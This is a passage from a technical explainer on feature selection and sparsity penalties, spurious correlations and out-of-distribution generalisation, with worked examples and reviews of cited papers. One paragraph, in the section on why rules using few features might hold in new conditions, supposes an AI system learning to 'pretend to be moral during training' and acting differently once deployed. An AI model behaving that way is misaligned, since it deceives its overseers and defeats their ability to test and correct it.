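| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| CancelOut | 34 | 61 | 38 | 56 |
| Choosing at random | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

The last row is calculated from the sizes tested. It is well above zero because the smallest version of each data set has no decoys, so any choice scores 100% on that version.

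The random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses no neural network, did worst on XOR, where neither feature helps on its own. LassoNet found both XOR features at every size up to 512 and neither at 1,024 or 2,048. CancelOut multiplies each input by a gate between 0 and 1. The version in the table penalises the sum of the gates, so it is close to the simple L1 mask. The only penalty on the network's own weights was very weak, so the rescaling loophole is still open, and this may partly explain CancelOut's modest scores.

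The benchmark did not include random gates. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* reported that its own gates and hard concrete gates both ranked the two relevant features first in an XOR problem with added noise. Tree-based methods did equally well on that problem, so it was probably an easier test than the one in the table.

Passemiers and colleagues trained a random forest on the features selected by each method, using 11 real data sets. Most of the differences in score between methods were small. The exception was Madelon, a data set built to test feature selection, with 20 relevant features. There, the forest scored 0.950 with LassoNet's features and 0.697 with CancelOut's (1 is perfect). Across all 11 data sets, the random forest's own feature selection ranked best on average among the 21 methods, and LassoNet ranked second.

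Finding the right columns matters mainly because it improves predictions. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) measured this improvement in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*. They added random columns to 12 real data sets until half the columns were noise, then trained an ordinary network with and without feature selection. Their method, Deep Lasso, penalises how strongly the training loss responds to changes in each input. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.3% on data about eye movements, from 94.1% to 95.9% on a set of object images, and from 79.8% to 81.4% on particle-physics data. Without selection, accuracy on the eye-movement data fell to 50.2% when three-quarters of the columns were noise.

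Using every column ranked 8.08 on average among the ten options. Deep Lasso and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, tied for the best average rank at 2.33, and LassoNet averaged 5.16. A simple statistical test of each column on its own came close to the best at 2.66, so pure noise in ordinary data is fairly easy to remove. Unneeded columns were harder to remove when Cherepanova and colleagues added noisy copies of real columns, or products of two real columns. These additions are largely redundant but still predict the label, so testing each column on its own gives little reason to reject them.

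The gain also depends on the model, because a mask adds less to one that already ignores most of the irrelevant features. The ordinary network lost more accuracy to noise than either XGBoost or a transformer designed for tables. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the transformer's attention mechanism, which reweights its inputs for each example, may filter out some of the noise.

### Memorised exceptions

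Noise columns can also make it easier for a model to rely on a spurious cue. Suppose a model predicts the animal from the background. It gets cows on sand wrong, and these mistakes raise the training loss. But each photograph has its own pattern of coin tosses in the noise columns, and with enough columns the model can use that pattern to correct its prediction for one photograph while hardly affecting the others. Once it has memorised the cows on sand this way, they no longer raise the training loss when it relies on the background.

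Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analysed this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. When many models fit every training example, training favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Memorising an example increases this sum, so training favours models that memorise few examples. A model that follows the spurious cue has to memorise only the exceptions to it, whereas one that follows a noisier core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples. In the running example of 200 photographs, a model that follows the background has to memorise about 30, and one that follows the hump has to memorise about 40.

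Their theorem concerns the worst group, the combination of label and cue on which the model has the highest error rate. If the cue is almost noise-free and matches the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, then with enough noise features the error in the worst group is at least two-thirds. With no noise features it can be below a quarter, but only if the examples where cue and label disagree get extra weight in the training loss, so that each group counts equally. This reweighting penalises the model heavily for following the cue, unless it has memorised those examples, because the loss on them is then close to zero and multiplying it by a large weight changes little.

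Experiments on images agreed with the theory. In a task where hair colour was correlated with gender, the smallest network trained with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the largest ones exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower. On synthetic data, replacing the spurious features with noise removed the harm from larger models, so those features were responsible. Without reweighting, the worst-group error in the hair-colour task was above 50% at every size. Discarding examples until all the groups were the same size gave a worst-group error of 15.1%, even for a large network.

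Removing noise with a mask could therefore reduce shortcut learning, but the evidence from Sagawa and colleagues is indirect. Their experiments varied model size and the strength of a squared penalty, neither of which selects input features. A strong squared penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but did not help models trained in the ordinary way. A mask would probably need reweighting too, because a size penalty on its own tends to keep the background. In the running example, giving the four combinations of animal and background equal weight makes the background match the animal half the time. The background then no longer helps predict the animal, so the size penalty can remove it along with the noise. But reweighting requires someone to record the background of every training photograph.

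## Why a rule that uses few features might hold in new conditions

More training examples protect a model against noise columns, because random values are unlikely to keep matching the labels, but they don't protect it against a feature that never varies in the training data. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then given a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. The network may have learned to tell cats from dogs whatever the pixel's colour, or it may have learned to do so when the pixel is red and to give the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules are right on every training photograph, and a network can represent the second almost as easily as the first. Nobody expects a real network to fail like this, but classical learning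 theory doesn't explain why, because it assumes that the training and deployment data come from the same distribution.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle in 1946, and its best-known version uses a word he invented later, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before, say, 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far was green, so it was also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2030.

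Most people would reject the grue hypothesis as needlessly complicated. Aaronson and colleagues measure this complication by counting features. Suppose we know two things about a gem: the time, and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the kind of gem. The grue version switches its prediction in 2030, so it also uses the time, and a learner limited to one feature cannot learn it. Similarly, the rule that ignores the red pixel uses one feature fewer than the rule that depends on it.

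Their interest in the puzzle comes from AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A system trained on examples of moral behaviour might learn the rule "be moral" or the rule "pretend to be moral during training". If it can tell training from deployment, no outside test during training will show which rule it learned. Like grue, the second rule depends on one extra feature, whether training is still going on.

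The argument has four premises:

1. The world reaches the learner already divided into n distinguished features.
2. The true rule, which gives the correct labels, uses at most k of them.
3. The learner prefers rules that use few features, and here considers only those that use at most k.
4. The training and deployment data overlap on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. They can differ in any way on the others.

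### The theorem

Let f be the true rule, which is the same in training and deployment, and let h be the learned rule. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, so A contains at most 2k features. In the simplest version of the theorem, the joint distribution of the features in A must be identical in training and deployment, meaning that every combination of their values is just as common in both. Suppose the number of training examples, m, satisfies

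m ≥ C × (V + k log n) / ε × log(1 / (δε)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that uses at most k features and labels all m examples correctly will have an error rate of at most ε on any deployment data that meet the condition on A. The remaining symbols are:

- ε is the error rate we are willing to accept in deployment.
- δ is the risk we accept of drawing a misleading set of training examples.
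- V is the VC dimension of the rules allowed on k features, which is the largest number of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. If any rule on k yes-or-no columns is allowed, V is 2^k.
- C is a fixed constant.

(Here n counts features, whereas in some earlier formulas it counted examples.)

The first half of the proof covers only the training distribution. A rule with an error rate above ε labels all m random examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εm). As with the coin-toss columns, one of many bad rules might still fit them all by luck. In a table of 104 yes-or-no columns, there are 182,104 ways to choose three columns and 256 rules for each choice, or about 47 million rules. With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, about 445 examples are enough to eliminate all the bad ones. With 10,400 columns, about 720 examples are enough. If a rule could use all 104 columns in any way,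 it could treat each of the 2 × 10³¹ possible examples separately, and we could learn nothing from the training data about examples it doesn't contain.

The term k log n comes from having to find the right features. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features out of n, and the logarithm of n^k is k log n. The term V comes from having to learn the rule once the features are known. The theorem uses the VC dimension instead of a count of rules because there can be infinitely many rules on features such as age or brightness.

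The second half of the proof shows that the error rate from training also holds in deployment. Whether h and f disagree about an example depends only on the features in A, since neither rule uses any others. If every combination of those features is as common in deployment as in training, so are the disagreements. The top-left pixel can turn yellow, and every other feature outside A can change too, without affecting the error rate.

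Earlier bounds, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed from 2006 onwards, depend on how well the rules available to the learner can distinguish training data from deployment data. If a pixel is always red in training and always yellow in deployment, those rules can distinguish the two perfectly, and the bounds guarantee nothing even if the learned rule ignores the pixel.

Exact agreement on A is rare, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for approximate overlap. For some number r between 0 and 1, any event involving the features in A that has probability p of at least ε in deployment must have had probability at least r × p in training. The number of examples needed is the same as before, with rε in place of ε. For example, if some combination of core features occurs in 10% of deployment examples but only 1% of training examples, r is at most 0.1, and the learner needs more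 than ten times as many examples. If the combination never occurs in training, r is 0 and no number of examples is enough.

### Which features count

We can't count features without a list of them, and Goodman's puzzle applies to that list too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, grue has a partner, "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2030 if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. In English, we define grue and bleen using green, blue and a date, but speakers whose basic words were grue and bleen would have to define green as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before 2030 and bleen". The two languages are symmetrical, so neither their grammar nor their meaning shows that green is the simpler idea.

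The number of features in a rule depends on this choice of language. Suppose we still describe each gem by the time and its kind, but label it "grue" or "bleen" instead of "green" or "blue". Before 2030, the new labels divide the gems exactly as the old ones did. But "emeralds are grue" now uses one feature and "emeralds are green" uses two, so a learner that prefers few features predicts that the first new emerald of 2030 will be blue. The premise of distinguished features must therefore cover the labels as well as the inputs.

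Aaronson and colleagues accept that some such premise is necessary, and give sight and hearing as examples of channels that come to us already separated. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Neither answer derives the right features from the training data, so an engineer who applies a size penalty makes an assumption before training, when choosing the columns. This assumption is a large one for photographs. The red-pixel example treats "cat or dog" as a single feature, but a network has to compute it from thousands of pixels, and someone has to decide which of the network's internal quantities to count.

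A milder problem arises when the columns themselves are arbitrary mixtures. The first layer of a network typically computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a rule that used one feature before this step may use all of them after it. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extended their theorem to what they call subspace juntas. These are rules of the form

f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a k × n table of weights that turns the n features into k weighted sums, and g is a rule that uses only those sums. A rule on k features is the special case in which each sum contains just one feature. The overlap condition now applies to the sums that f and h use, taken together. The individual features can change in any way that leaves the joint distribution of these sums the same.

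This flexibility increases the number of examples needed for the guarantee. If g combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, the VC dimension is at most a constant times kn, plus a term that doesn't depend on n. With k = 3 and 10,000 features, kn is 30,000, while k log n is about 28. A better proof could not remove the dependence on n, because the VC dimension is n even when g only checks whether a single weighted sum is positive. This agrees with Ng's result that rotation-invariant methods can need a number of examples proportional to the number of features. The theorem also requires some limit on g. If g switches between 0 and 1 at every whole number, a single weighted sum can label arbitrarily large sets of examples in every possible way, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

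Subspace juntas do not solve the grue problem, because grue is not a weighted sum of features. If we write green as +1 and blue as −1, and examination before 2030 as +1 and anything else as −1, an object is grue when the *product* of the two numbers is +1. The extended theorem protects against mixing the features by addition, but not against redefining them by multiplication.

### Whether the rules use few features

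The premise that the true rule uses few features suits some tasks better than others. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* describes a favourable case in language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its theoretical framework, an idealised model can handle texts longer than those in its training data as long as each token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. The premise suits the smooth targets that Petrini and colleagues studied less well, because they vary in every direction. If the true rule needs more than k features, the theorem does not apply. There may be no rule on k features that fits the data, or the only one that fits may rely on a spurious cue.

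A size penalty is one way to make the learner prefer few features. The theorem covers any rule on k features that fits the training data, but it does not provide a way to find one. Aaronson and colleagues list practical algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem.

Ordinary training sometimes produces a related preference without any penalty. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what models learn about inputs that never occur in training. In the case closest to the red pixel, every feature is +1 or −1, and one of them is always +1 in the training data. They proved that certain linear networks largely ignore this frozen feature if their starting weights are small. Early in training, the constant term in the last layer changes much faster than the weights, so it fits the constant part of the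 answer before the frozen feature gains much weight.

They found a more general preference for rules of low degree in several kinds of model. Any rule on such features can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the number of features in the largest product. Suppose the true rule is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always +1 in training. The lowest-degree rule that fits is x₂ + x₃x₄, which drops x₁. In experiments with 15 features, a small transformer and a random-features model (a network in which only the last layer learns) both came very close to the lowest-degree rule on all three test problems. An ordinary network with four hidden layers showed the preference more weakly.

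However, a low-degree rule can use many features. Suppose the true rule is x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in training. Between two rules of the same degree, the definition that Abbe and colleagues use favours the one with the smaller sum of squared weights. It therefore favours ½x₁ + ½x₂, with a sum of ½, over x₁ alone, with a sum of 1. A model that learns ½x₁ + ½x₂ outputs 0 whenever the two features differ in deployment. A size penalty would keep only one of them, but the training data doesn't determine which.

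### When the overlap fails

The overlap condition can fail because of a feature that the true rule uses. In an example from Abbe and colleagues, the label is the majority of three yes-or-no votes. In the training data, the first two votes are never both no. The lowest-degree rule that fits these data gives the wrong answer when the first two votes are no and the third is yes. This rule uses the same three features as the true rule, so a smaller mask would not help.

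The condition can also fail because of a feature that only the learned rule uses. Suppose the hump always identifies the animal and the background matches the animal in every training photograph. A rule that uses only the background fits the training data with one feature, just as the true rule does. For this learned rule, A contains both the hump and the background. If the two match only half the time in deployment, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Checking the features one at a time would not reveal the problem if half the animals are camels and half the photographs show sand in both training and deployment, because only the pairing of hump and background has changed.

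The cues in the running example are imperfect, so it needs the theorem's version for noisy labels. This version applies to whichever rule on k features makes the fewest training errors. Its bound is

deployment error ≤ (a + b) / r + ε.

Here a is the lowest training error rate that any rule on k features can achieve, and b is the lowest sum of training and deployment error rates for any single such rule. The set A now contains the features used by the learned rule and by the rule that achieves b. The number of examples needed also grows faster, in proportion to 1/(rε)².

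We can calculate this bound for k = 3. In the 60% version of the running example, the best rule in training follows the majority of the three core cues, and its error rate is 10.4% in both training and deployment. Here a = 10.4%, b = 20.8% and r = 1, so the bound is 31.2% plus ε, about three times the actual error rate. In the 85% version, the best rule in training uses the background and two core cues. Now r is about 0.32 and the bound is 92% plus ε, while the rule's actual error rate in deployment is 20%. So with noisy labels, the guarantee is loose even when no relevant feature has changed, and it can be useless when the learned rule uses the background.

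Models can also succeed without overlap. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained an image generator on pictures of circles that varied in background colour, circle colour and size. Each property had two values, and the training data contained only four of the eight combinations. The generator still produced accurate pictures of the other four. Because all three properties matter for this task, a guarantee based on overlap would not cover the missing combinations.

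Ge and colleagues explain such successes by assuming instead that, of all the rules that fit the training distribution equally well, the true one is the simplest by some measure fixed in advance. They tested this on a small network that had to copy three numbers from input to output. Networks trained to give wrong answers on the missing combinations had larger weights than a network that gave the right ones. The assumption can apply where overlap fails, but it is false whenever the simplest rule relies on a spurious cue.

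### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also used 2024 data from the US Census Bureau to predict whether an adult's income exceeds $50,000 a year. They took data on 81,451 Californians, used 80% of it to train an L1-penalised logistic regression model and the rest for validation, then tested the model on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns. Of these, 287 came from the ten features in the standard version of the task, such as age, education and occupation. The other 424 came from related prediction tasks and were included as possible nuisance columns.

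The experiment used 17 penalty strengths, with five random splits of the California data for each. The table gives some of the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people above the income threshold and the accuracy for people below it.

| Columns kept (average) | Balanced accuracy, California validation | Balanced accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
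| 52 | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 604 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 701 | 0.877 | 0.790 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Balanced accuracy in Texas peaks at 0.868 with about 102 columns and falls to 0.773 with about 702. The California validation score barely changes over the same range, so it does not reveal the decline. The validation score is highest with about 449 columns, and a model chosen on that basis scores 0.862 in Texas. This is only slightly below the best result because the peak is broad. Every tested model with 75 to 311 columns scores within 0.3 percentage points of the maximum.

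Most of the drop in score comes when the penalty is very weak, and the number of columns cannot explain all of it. Between the last two rows, the penalty becomes 20 times weaker and the model gains about one column, yet its score in Texas falls by 1.7 points. Weakening an L1 penalty also lets the weights of the kept columns grow, so shrinkage accounts for part of the benefit. One could measure how much by keeping the same columns and varying only the size of their weights.

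Some of the nuisance columns were also bound to change between the states. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced these prediction tasks, includes a state code in its feature lists. This code has one value for everyone in California and another for everyone in Texas, much like the red pixel. The lists also include codes for local areas, which identify a place only in combination with the state. The experiment is therefore a fairly easy test for a size penalty and provides less evidence about cues that change in subtler ways.

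Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association between using few features and doing well in Texas. They measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states, and found that the largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns. But they compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns their joint distribution. They also could not check the overlap condition directly because nobody knows which features the true rule for income uses.

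A larger comparison suggests caution about discarding features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate, in both the original domain and new ones, than models restricted to features with a causal influence on the outcome.

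*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some non-causal features are stable across domains, which gives an advantage to models that use them, and that several of the causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome. Under the definition used here, a stable feature is core even if it is not a cause, and removing it lowers accuracy in both old and new conditions. The comparison does not directly test a size penalty, because such a penalty selects features by how well they predict. But too strong a penalty also lowers accuracy. In the census experiment, the model with eight columns did worse in Texas than the one with 604.

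## When the smallest mask keeps the spurious cue

In the running example, we can work out exactly which columns a size penalty keeps. Let the training loss be the error rate, so that a mask costs

training error + λ × (number of columns kept).

Suppose also that there are enough photographs for chance matches to disappear. The hundred coin-toss columns then never lower the error, so any λ above 0 removes them all. That leaves the three core cues, each right 80% of the time, and the background.

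A model that uses one core cue is wrong on 20% of photographs, and adding a second core cue does not reduce the error. Both cues are wrong in 4% of photographs (0.2 × 0.2). They disagree in another 32%, where the model can only guess and is wrong half the time, so the total error is 4% + 16% = 20%. With three core cues, the model follows the majority. It errs when all three are wrong (0.2³ = 0.8%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%), so its error falls to 10.4%.

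### The weak cue and the strong cue

In the 60% version, the background alone has an error of 0.40. Adding it to one or three core cues doesn't change the error, because the best rule never follows the background over a single core cue or the majority of three. Adding it to two core cues settles their disagreements, for an error of 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.168, but a third core cue in its place gives a lower error for the same penalty. The choice is then between three core cues, with a penalised error of 0.104 + 3λ, and one, with 0.20 + λ. Three are better if 2λ is less than 0.096, so any λ between 0 and 0.048 selects exactly the three core cues, as intended.

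In the 85% version, the background alone has an error of 0.15. Adding two core cues lowers the error to 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.15 = 0.088. With all three core cues, the model follows them when they agree, which is wrong in 0.8% of photographs, and follows the background in the 48% where they split, so the error is 0.008 + 0.48 × 0.15 = 0.080. Replacing 0.15 with 0.50 throughout gives the deployment errors.

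| Columns kept | Training error | λ that selects them | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and three core cues | 0.080 | below 0.008 | 0.248 |
| Background and two core cues | 0.088 | 0.008 to 0.031 | 0.200 |
| Background alone | 0.150 | 0.031 to 0.35 | 0.500 |
| Three core cues | 0.104 | none | 0.104 |

The limits in the third column come from comparing neighbouring rows. Dropping one core cue from the full set adds 0.008 to the error and reduces the penalty by λ, so it lowers their sum once λ exceeds 0.008. Dropping the other two core cues adds another 0.062 to the error and reduces the penalty by a further 2λ, so it lowers the sum once λ exceeds 0.031. When λ is above 0.35, the empty mask has the lowest sum.

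No value of λ selects the three core cues, although they have by far the lowest deployment error. A slightly stronger penalty lowers the deployment error from 0.248 to 0.200, but increasing it further removes the last core cues, and the model then does no better than guessing.

Changing the loss function doesn't help. If we flip one background entry in fourteen at random, the altered column is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, so in the training data it is statistically identical to the hump. A model can therefore replace the hump with the background in any rule and do at least as well in training under any loss. The background becomes as good as a core cue when its training accuracy reaches 80%.

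The loss does affect how easily the penalty removes the weak cue. Measured in bits, as in the earlier calculations, the 60% background lowers the loss by about 0.010 when the model already has all three core cues. That is more than the AIC penalty for 200 examples, about 0.007 bits, so the background would stay in the mask under AIC. The BIC penalty of 0.019 bits is large enough to remove it.

### A cue that summarises the core features

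The background in the running example has information of its own to offer. A cue can also end up in the mask when everything it contributes in training is already present in the core features. Suppose the label is a number, Y = X₁ + X₂, where the core features X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The cue is

S = 0.7X₁ + 0.7X₂ + noise,

with just enough noise to bring its variance to 1. Its covariance with each core feature is 0.7. In deployment it is unrelated to both.

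Let the lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. As we lower λ from a large value, the first feature to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest covariance with the label. The cue's covariance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, compared with 1 for each core feature, so the cue enters first. From λ = 1.4 down to about 0.067, only the cue has a nonzero weight. Below that, all three features have nonzero weights, and the cue's weight is 20λ, which reaches zero only at λ = 0.

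At λ = 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.05 in training and 3.69 in deployment. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of 2. At λ = 0.01, the cue's weight is only 0.2 and the deployment error is 0.085. Here a weaker penalty is better, which is the opposite of what happens with noise columns.

An L0 penalty, which counts the features exactly, instead selects just the two core features when λ is below 0.02, because half the mean squared error is 0.02 with the cue alone and 0 with the core features. Above 0.02, it too keeps only the cue, until λ is so large that it keeps nothing.

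Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can find the right features in a linear model. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition, which applies to each feature that the true rule doesn't use. We can check it as follows:

1. Find the weights that best predict this feature from the features in the true rule.
2. Reverse the sign of a weight if its feature has a negative weight in the true rule.
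3. Add up the results. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1.

For the cue, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the condition fails. If the label were X₁ − X₂ instead, the sum would be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the lasso would not select the cue. A cue is therefore most dangerous when it combines the core features with the same signs as the label does, as a good summary of them would.

Zhao and Yu proved that if the sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso selects exactly the right features with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, provided λ shrinks towards 0 slowly enough. They also proved that a slightly weaker form of the condition is necessary. When this weaker condition fails, neither more data nor a different λ makes the selection reliable. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) contains a similar result for noiseless labels, like those in this example.

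When the condition fails, the lasso usually still keeps the core features. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) showed that, under a weaker condition, the lasso selects all the important variables with high probability, along with some others. In our example, this happens when λ is below 0.067. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) notes that the irrepresentable condition becomes restrictive when there are many features, and uses this to explain why the lasso tends to include many false positives. A few extra features may not matter to a statistician who wants a shortlist, but one of them may be the spurious cue that fails in deployment.

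### L1 and L2 penalties on correlated features

A squared (L2) penalty on a linear model, known as ridge regression, never removes a feature, but it might still reduce the model's reliance on a cue. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) compared L1 and L2 penalties in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* Their linear model has three kinds of input: "known concepts", which experts trust as causes of the outcome; "unknown concepts", which are causes that nobody has identified; and shortcuts, which the analyst can't tell apart from the unknown concepts. They claim that an L1 penalty can increase reliance on a shortcut, while an L2 penalty always shrinks the shortcut's weight or leaves it unchanged.

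Their argument about L1 considers a shortcut that exactly copies an unknown concept in training. Without a penalty, a common solution splits the weight equally between the two. The weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have an L1 size of 1, so an L1 penalty doesn't favour any of them, contrary to their claim that it moves all the weight to one feature, possibly the shortcut. They are still right that L1 offers no guarantee, because putting all the weight on the shortcut is one of the best solutions. An L0 penalty does favour using only one of the two, but it doesn't favour the core feature over the shortcut.

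The claim about L2 is wrong, as a case with two features shows. Let the label equal a single core feature, so that its true weight is 1 and the cue's is 0, and let the cue have a correlation of 0.8 with the core feature. Both have variance 1. Without a penalty, linear regression finds the true weights. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error, and the cue's weight becomes

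0.8λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64).

At λ = 0.5, the cue's weight is about 0.25 and the core feature's weight is 0.53. The cue's weight rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 at λ = 0.6, then slowly falls as the penalty shrinks all the weights. The lasso gives the cue a weight of 0 at every λ because the irrepresentable condition holds (0.8 is below 1).

The proof is wrong because it omits a rotation. Hong and colleagues rewrite the weights in terms of uncorrelated directions, and ridge regression does shrink the weight along each one, but the proof never converts the shrunken weights back into weights on the features. Here the two directions are the sum of the features, which varies a lot, and their difference, which varies little. The true weights (1, 0) are half the sum direction, (1, 1), plus half the difference direction, (1, −1), and these two parts cancel for the cue. At λ = 0.5, ridge regression multiplies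 the first part by 0.78 and the second by 0.29, so they no longer cancel and the cue gets a weight of (0.78 − 0.29)/2, or about 0.25.

The paper's own experiments also contradict the claim. In one, the shortcut was a mixture of a known and an unknown concept in the training data and random in the test data. The table gives the test mean squared error as the shortcut's correlation with the unknown concept increases.

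| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.06 | 0.659 | 0.000 | 0.184 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.598 |
| 0.24 | 0.437 | 0.000 | 1.019 |
| 0.33 | 0.332 | 0.000 | 1.318 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.480 |

At correlations of about 0.15 and above, the L2 penalty is worse than no penalty, while L1 removes the problem completely up to 0.33. The models trained without a penalty had almost no training error but a substantial test error, which is possible only if the shortcut was very nearly an exact mixture of the other features. Many sets of weights then fit equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial weights, so the column without a penalty needs careful interpretation.

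Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about L2 for data with many features. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by how closely a model's output still follows the original label when the core part of the input comes from an unrelated example. If the labels depend only on the core features and there are enough examples to determine the weights, unpenalised regression shows no such reliance on average, but ridge regression does. Under some conditions, including uncorrelated core features and many examples per feature, they proved that the λ with the lowest test error on data like the training data lies in a range where this reliance is still rising with λ. Choosing λ by validation on such data therefore favours some reliance on the cue.

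They also showed that a very wide network whose hidden layer stays random behaves like ridge regression with a positive λ, even when its own penalty is 0. This helps explain why the ordinary two-layer networks in their experiments relied on colour or background even without a penalty.

L2 is sometimes the safer choice. When the cue summarises two core features, the lasso gives it a weight of up to 1.33, whereas ridge regression never gives it more than about 0.61. With λ = 0.1, ridge regression has a deployment error of 0.83, compared with 3.69 for the lasso. So L1 tends to do better when a cue is a poor copy of one core feature, and L2 when a cue can replace several.

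### When the penalties succeeded

Hong and colleagues also derived conditions under which each penalty eliminates a shortcut. The L1 condition applies to a shortcut that is exactly *a* times a known concept plus *b* times an unknown one, where both concepts raise the label. If *a* and *b* are positive, the condition requires *a* + *b* to be at most 1, which is essentially the irrepresentable condition again.

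They add, incorrectly, that standardising the data, so that every feature has variance 1, makes a + b equal to 1 and thus satisfies the condition. For uncorrelated concepts, standardising makes a² + b² equal to 1. Values of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy this, but they add up to 1.4. More generally, if the concepts are not perfectly correlated and a and b are positive, standardising makes a + b greater than 1.

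Their main synthetic experiments used the label

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

where the C's are known concepts and the U's unknown ones. The penalties did not apply to the known concepts, except in EYE, a method that combines L1 and L2 terms. There were three shortcuts, each replaced by random values in the test data:

- The first was 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂. Every penalty removed it from the linear model, because the known concepts could do the same job free of charge.
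- The second was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂. L1 gave it all the weight that belonged to the unknown concepts, and L2 spread the weight over all three.
- The third was the label plus noise. L1, L2 and EYE all failed to remove it.

In the second result, L1 favours the shortcut because it fits the same training labels with a smaller total weight. The label equals 4C₁ plus the shortcut, so one weight on the shortcut replaces two on the unknown concepts. After standardising, the shortcut needs a weight of 2.29, while the unknown concepts need weights of 1 and 2, for a total of 3.

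Another method, causal effect regularisation, removed all three shortcuts from the linear model. It penalises features more heavily the smaller their estimated effect on the outcome. But in these experiments Hong and colleagues set the estimates by hand, with a tiny value for the shortcut. The result shows how well a penalty works after someone has done the hard part of identifying the shortcut.

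When they applied the penalties to the first layer of a neural network, even the first shortcut remained. They suggest that depth weakens the penalty. The rescaling loophole is a likely reason, since they penalised only the first layer.

Results on less artificial data were mixed. On coloured digits, where colour matched the label in training but the match was reversed in the test, raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved AUC by almost 0.9. (AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) However, the known concepts came from a network trained on digits with random colours, so the model already had information about shape that was free of the colour cue.

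On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, models had to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it, and the shortcut was the presence of negation words such as "not". Penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on these words but also made the predictions worse. On hospital records, models had to predict how long patients stay in intensive care. Hong and colleagues added ten artificial shortcuts based on the answer, and these were hard to remove with the penalties.

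### Which cue a network learns

Often several small sets of features fit the training data about equally well, and the penalty doesn't determine which one the mask keeps. In neural networks, this depends partly on what Hermann and colleagues call availability, or how easily a model can extract a feature from its input. They contrast it with predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label.

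To separate availability from predictivity, they generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time or less. They embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers, multiplying the shortcut by a larger factor to make it more available. They compared each trained network with the best possible classifier, because the shortcut's predictivity justified some reliance on it. When both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks did so more strongly, while linear models were nearly unbiased.

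In their theory for networks with one hidden layer, each feature has an amplification a and a number μ that increases with its predictivity, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the 85% feature by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make the network more sensitive to it than to the 90% feature. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact factor is uncertain, but it suggests that a small amplification can be sufficient.

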